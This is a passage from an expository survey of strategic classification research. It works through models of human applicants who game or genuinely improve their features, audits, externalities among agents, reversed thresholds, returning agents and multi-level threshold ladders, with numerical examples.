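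The simulated agents' biases came from prospect theory, and the winning classifier was trained on the assumption that agents have such biases. The researchers varied the strength of the biases between agents, so the classifier didn't need exact values. But the results show only how much a decision-maker would gain if prospect theory described people well, not whether it does.

Lv and colleagues use two data sets of people's choices, one on job hiring and one on medical treatment, which they credit to the 2025 version of Ebrahimi and colleagues' study. (The 2024 preprint describes only the college application task.) Assuming biased agents instead of rational ones raised accuracy from 68.4% to 79.8% on the hiring data and from 71.9% to 78.3% on the medical data. It also cut the average distance between the predicted changes and those people actually made, by half for hiring and by about a third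 for medical treatment. The biased model would be expected to match people's choices better, because Lv and colleagues fitted its parameters to these same data sets, while the rational model has no parameters to fit.

Lv and colleagues also cite *How Strategic Agents Respond* (Xie, Rauch and Zhang, 2025) as evidence that people depart from the rational model. The paper compares analytical models with responses generated by large language models. Those responses are evidence about people only to the extent that language models make the same mistakes as people.

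## Other rewards, linked agents, audits and real improvement

An agent can understand the rule and respond to it perfectly but still differ from the standard model's agent, because the model also makes assumptions about what agents want and what effects their changes have.

### Agents who want the right decision

When agents have individual rewards, as in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, agent i maximizes

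γᵢ f(x') − c(x, x'),

where γᵢ is negative for an agent who prefers rejection. Levanon and Rosenfeld argue that a favorable decision needn't be a positive one, and they single out the case where agents and the decision-maker want the same thing. A placement test for an advanced class might be like this. Students who would do well want to get in, and students who would struggle prefer to stay out, so γᵢ is γ for the qualified and −γ for everyone else.

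The agent's problem hardly changes. A student who wants to stay out but scores above the threshold moves to just below it if that costs less than γ. With a distance cost, the farthest a student will move is therefore the same in both directions.

But raising the threshold is a mistake when students want the right decision. Take the earlier population, in which unqualified applicants average 8 points and qualified ones 12, with a standard deviation of 1 and equal numbers of each. If nobody changes their score, a threshold of 10 misclassifies 2.3% of them. If students want the right decision and can change their scores by up to 2 points, every qualified student who starts with at least 8 points gets in, and every unqualified student who starts below 12 stays out. The error rate falls to about 0.003%. A threshold of 12, which would be right for standard agents, would exclude qualified students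 who start below 10 and raise the error rate to about 1.1%.

Levanon and Rosenfeld report that this case exposes a weakness of standard max-margin losses, the family that includes the hinge loss. The hinge loss on presented features is 1 for every student who moves, although all of these moves lead to correct decisions. The strategic hinge loss avoids this if it also includes a number z, which is 1 for an agent who wants acceptance and −1 for one who wants rejection. The loss is then

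max{0, 1 − y(w·x − b + zR)}.

When z always equals the label y, as it does here, the reach R lowers everyone's loss.

### When one agent's change affects another

Books are cheap when few families want them, but the price would rise if every family filled its attic with them, as Hossain, Micha and colleagues (2024) point out in *Strategic Classification with Externalities*. The risk of detection can also rise as more people cheat. A university may not notice a few applicants who falsely claim to be top of their class, but many such claims could lead it to check everyone.

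Hossain and colleagues therefore subtract a third term from the agent's utility:

gᵢ (w·x'ᵢ) − c(xᵢ, x'ᵢ) − Σⱼ t(xᵢ, x'ᵢ, xⱼ, x'ⱼ).

Here gᵢ is what agent i gains per point of score, and t is the harm to agent i from the choices of each other agent j. Each agent's best response now depends on the other agents' choices as well as the classifier, so the model predicts a Nash equilibrium among the agents.

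There is exactly one such equilibrium if three conditions hold:

- the cost is proportional to the squared Euclidean distance;
- any two agents harm each other equally;
- the total harm to each agent is a smooth, convex function of everyone's changes.

The second condition guarantees that there is a single function, called a potential, that rises or falls by exactly as much as the utility of whichever agent moves. Agents who take turns responding to one another therefore all increase the same function, and the other two conditions ensure that it has only one maximum.

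Suppose two applicants have one feature each, which starts at 0 and cannot go below 0. An applicant who raises the feature by a gains a, loses a² from making the change, and suffers a harm equal to half the square of the two applicants' combined change. Without the harm, each would raise the feature by 0.5. With it, each applicant's best response is a third of (1 − the other's change). If they take turns responding, the first moves to 0.33, the second moves to 0.22, the first drops back to 0.26, and they soon settle at 0.25 each. Their net gain is then 0.06 each, compared with 0.25 without the harm.

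The equilibrium shifts only gradually when the weights change. Hossain and colleagues use this to prove that a decision-maker can learn a good classifier from a limited number of examples, even if the number of agents varies. In their tests on artificial data, classifiers trained on truthful features did badly in nearly every setting, but less badly when there were more agents.

The uniqueness result depends on a reward that rises steadily with the score. Suppose instead that two applicants are both below the threshold for a place, which is worth 1 to each of them. Reaching the threshold costs an applicant 0.6, or 1.2 if the other does it too, because they compete for the same tutor. If either applicant reaches it, the other is better off not trying. Both outcomes are equilibria, so even a decision-maker who knows everything about the two applicants can't predict which one will get in.

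Hossain and colleagues' model also leaves out competition for a fixed number of places, since each agent's result depends only on its own features.

### The risk of getting caught

In the standard model, the only downside to faking a feature is the effort it takes. But lenders verify income and colleges check documents. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) let the decision-maker choose both how much weight to give each feature and how often to check it.

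Their model separates gaming, which changes only the features the decision-maker sees, from improvement, which changes the agent's actual features. An applicant can raise the income on a form by forging a payslip (gaming) or by finding a better job (improvement).

Let a be the agent's honest changes and b its faked ones, with costs C_I(a) and C_G(b). Let P(b) be the probability that an audit catches the agent, and q the penalty. An agent whose changes reach the threshold expects

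γ − C_I(a) − C_G(b) − P(b)(γ + q).

The last term includes γ because an agent who gets caught loses the acceptance and also pays the penalty. If P is always zero, the agent again compares the reward only with the costs of changing.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that the chance of detection depends on which features the agent fakes, not on how far it changes them. Two results from the standard model therefore survive. Agents who move still stop exactly at the threshold, and if costs are linear they still change only the feature that gets them there most cheaply. Audits affect which feature that is. For an agent who is s points short, faking feature j has an effective price of

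s kⱼ/wⱼ + pⱼ(γ + q),

where kⱼ is the cost of faking one unit, wⱼ the feature's weight and pⱼ the probability of detection. The agent fakes if the lowest of these prices is below both the cost of improving honestly and the value of acceptance.

In the paper's example, a lender gives equal weight to income, a credential and self-reported assets, and an applicant is one point short. Earning the credential would cost 0.6 and faking the assets 0.2. Changing the income would cost more, whether done honestly or not. An applicant caught faking loses the acceptance, worth 1, and incurs a penalty of 1, for a total loss of 2. If audits detect 5% of fakes, the expected cost of faking the assets is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant fakes them. If audits detect 40%, the expected cost is 0.2 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead.

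The switch happens at a detection rate of 20%, where both options cost 0.6. But that rate would not stop everyone from faking. For an applicant two points short, the credential would cost 1.2 and faking the assets only 0.8, because the expected loss from getting caught is the same for a big lie as for a small one. Stopping all faking requires a detection rate of one third.

Audits sometimes flag honest applicants, so more auditing isn't always better. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that welfare is highest when detection is just strong enough to deter gaming. Agents respond only to the detection rate multiplied by what they would lose, so rare audits with harsh penalties deter them just as effectively as frequent audits with mild ones. They find that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers rare audits with harsh penalties, while a social planner prefers frequent audits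 with mild ones.

A lender can audit a feature that is informative but easy to fake instead of dropping it. But choosing which features to audit is NP-hard when there is a fixed limit on inspections and agents can game through overlapping sets of features.

### Changes that make an agent better qualified

Honest improvement can also change the label. Shrivastava and colleagues draw the label from an agent's final features but keep the standard utility, γf(x') − c(x, x'). Agents therefore move to the same places as in the standard model, and only the measure of accuracy changes.

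In the earlier example, applicants' likelihoods of being qualified are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each applicant is willing to raise theirs by up to 0.25. The standard model's best threshold is 0.75, at which 75% of decisions are right. The applicants who move to 0.75 started at an average of 0.625. If their improvement is real, 75% of them are qualified instead of 62.5%, and accuracy rises to about 78%, but the best threshold is still 0.75.

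Shrivastava and colleagues state that with one feature, the best threshold lies between the one that is best without gaming and the standard model's. The upper limit doesn't hold for every population. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of being qualified is the square of the score, and the reach is 0.25. The standard model's best threshold is then about 0.957, but if improvement is real, a threshold of 0.98 is slightly more accurate (86.0% against 85.9%) because the applicants who still try for it improve more. The standard model's threshold is still nearly the best here, which fits their finding that it is a better substitute for the right threshold than one that ignores agents' responses.

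The model assumes that agents who acquire certain features are as likely to be qualified as agents who always had them. That may be reasonable for coursework or professional training, but it also implies that owning unread books would make a child do better at school. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti avoid this assumption by separating honest changes from faked ones, but the decision-maker then has to know which features agents can improve and which they can only fake.

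### Why the best rule can reward low scores

Shrivastava and colleagues consider only rules with non-negative weights, so a higher feature value never hurts an applicant. Penn (2025), in *Optimal classification with endogenous behavior*, drops this restriction. She proves that when agents choose whether to become qualified, some single-threshold rule is still the most accurate, but it may be reversed, accepting only agents who score below the threshold.

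In her model, each agent decides whether to comply, meaning to do the thing that the decision-maker is trying to detect, such as studying for a course. A noisy test then gives the agent a score, which tends to be higher for those who complied. If complying costs k, the agent's expected utility is

γ Pr[accepted | complied] − k if it complies, and γ Pr[accepted | did not comply] if it doesn't.

The agent complies if k is at most γ times the increase in its chance of acceptance from complying. Under a reversed threshold, complying lowers that chance, so fewer agents comply.

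An example in *Classification in Equilibrium* (Penn and Patty, 2025) shows how this can help accuracy. Acceptance is worth 4. The cost of complying follows a bell curve with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so 16% of agents have a negative cost and would comply without a reward, like students who enjoy the subject. Test scores average 1 for agents who comply and 0 for those who don't, with a standard deviation of 1. The table compares three rules, using error rates calculated from these numbers.

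| Rule | Agents who comply | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everyone | 15.9% | 0% | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| Accept scores of −0.26 or more | 91.1% | 5.3% | 9.5% | 85.2% |
| Accept scores of −1.55 or less | 7.5% | 5.6% | 7.4% | 87.0% |

The second rule is the best ordinary threshold. It leads most agents to comply, but the test is too noisy to distinguish them reliably from the few who don't. The third rule accepts about 6% of the agents who don't comply and almost none of those who do, so nearly all its acceptances are mistakes. But because it puts agents who comply at a disadvantage, more than half of those who would have complied anyway stop, and the decision-maker can then reject almost everybody and usually be right.

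This result would not occur with standard agents, because a rule can't change how many of them are qualified. When a rule can change that number, accuracy is a dangerous goal. For example, a school that followed the third rule would make good predictions about its pupils by discouraging them from studying.

Penn and Patty show that a different goal removes the problem. Their main condition is that the decision-maker finds the outcome at least as good if the agent complied as if it didn't, whichever decision it makes. Accuracy fails this condition because it counts rejecting an agent who didn't comply as a success and rejecting one who did as a failure. One goal that meets their conditions is to accept agents only when they are likely enough to have complied.

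If agents can also cheat, the best rule may need two cutoffs. Cheating costs a fraction of what complying costs and raises the expected score, but the agent still counts as unqualified. For normally distributed scores and similar families, Penn and Patty prove that the best rule either uses a single threshold, accepts only a middle band of scores, or rejects only a middle band.

In one of their examples, compliers score 2 points on average, cheaters 1.5 and everyone else 0. A rule that accepts only scores in a band from 0.85 to 1.08 gets 88% of decisions right, compared with 87% for the best single threshold, which is again reversed. Cheaters are the most likely to land in the band and compliers the least likely, so the band discourages complying as much as the reversed threshold does. It leads about 18% of agents to cheat, but they lower accuracy only slightly because most of them still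 miss the band.

### Agents who come back

Standard agents respond once, so they have no reason to hide anything about themselves. An agent who expects to return may accept a worse result now to mislead the decision-maker. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, study agents who maximize

Σₜ ρᵗ [utility in round t],

where the discount factor ρ, between 0 and 1, says how much a payoff in the next round is worth compared with one now. One of their examples of a returning agent is a tutoring school that prepares a new set of students for each exam.

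Suppose such a school sends one student with 9.5 points to the college in every round. A place is worth 1 and each point costs 0.5. The college doesn't know this, so it tries a threshold of 11. The first student could reach it at a cost of 0.75, for a net gain of 0.25. But the college would then learn how far applicants can move and permanently raise the threshold to 12, which would cost later students 1.25, more than a place is worth. If the first student doesn't add any points, the college keeps the threshold at 11. With ρ = 0.9, the school gives up 0.25 now by holding back the first student and gains 2.25 from later ones.

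The college can remove this temptation by reacting slowly. If it waits 22 rounds before acting on what the first student did, the school gains less than 0.25 from misleading the college, so the school might as well let the student in.

More generally, if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, all payoffs D or more rounds from now are together worth at most ρᴰ/(1 − ρ) today. An agent who can't influence the rule for D rounds will therefore never give up more than that today. With ρ = 0.9, a delay of 66 rounds keeps this loss below 0.01, so the agent nearly plays a best response. The decision-maker can keep learning during the delay by running several copies of its algorithm in turn, each using only the data from its own rounds.

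Haghtalab and colleagues apply this to Dong and colleagues' online learning problem. Regret still grows with the number of rounds to the power ¾, apart from logarithmic factors, but the bound is larger by a factor of about (1/(1 − ρ))^(1/4), or 1.8 for ρ = 0.9. However, agents in that problem maximize their score minus a cost that curves upwards, so an agent who gives up a little utility presents features only slightly different from the optimal ones. Standard agents receive an all-or-nothing reward, and those with little to gain from being accepted might not change their features at all, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to them directly.

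### A ladder of thresholds

Returning agents also have a reason to be honest, because only real skills last. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) studies an agent that moves through a series of levels, with higher rewards at higher levels. The agent moves up when its feature reaches the next level's threshold and drops back when its feature falls below the current level's threshold.

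In each round t the agent can add aₜ units of real skill at a cost of h each, or fake bₜ units at a lower cost of g each. It maximizes

Σₜ ρᵗ (reward for the level reached − h aₜ − g bₜ).

An agent carries a share κ of its real skill into the next round. It also gets a boost of δ for every level above the first, since doing well often brings better teaching or other help.

In a single round, the agent would always fake, because faking takes less effort than improving. But a unit of real skill today leaves κ units tomorrow and saves the agent κh in future effort, which is worth ρκh now. The net effort of improving is therefore (1 − ρκ)h per unit. If this is more than g, the agent never improves, whatever the thresholds. With ρ and κ both 0.8, it is 36% of h, so honest improvement is possible even when faking takes half as much effort as improving.

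Whether the agent improves depends on how far apart the thresholds are. Huang and colleagues set them δ/(1 − κ) apart. If δ is 0.5 and κ is 0.8, the thresholds for the second and third levels are 2.5 and 5. An agent that reaches the second level with a skill of 2.5 keeps 2 units and gains 0.5, so it starts the next round with 2.5 again. At the third level, an agent with 5 keeps 4 and gains 1. Each level therefore sustains the skill it requires, and the agent only has to add 2.5 units to reach the next one. If the thresholds were closer together, the agent could fake its way to a promotion, and the boost at the new level would supply the missing skill. If they were further apart, its skill would shrink after each promotion unless it kept working.

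Huang and colleagues prove that this ladder can lead agents to any level by honest effort alone if the reward for each level and the cost of faking are high enough. When h and ρ are both 0.8, adding 0.4 to the reward at each level is enough if faking has a cost of at least 0.38 per unit. Without the boost from higher levels, no set of thresholds can sustain skill above a certain limit.

The decision-maker has to know the agents well to design the levels well. Huang and colleagues simulated agents whose starting skills followed the distribution of FICO scores. Designing the levels with a 10% underestimate of how much skill agents retain reduced the decision-maker's payoff by 0.4%. A 10% overestimate reduced it by 82%, and every agent ended up faking.
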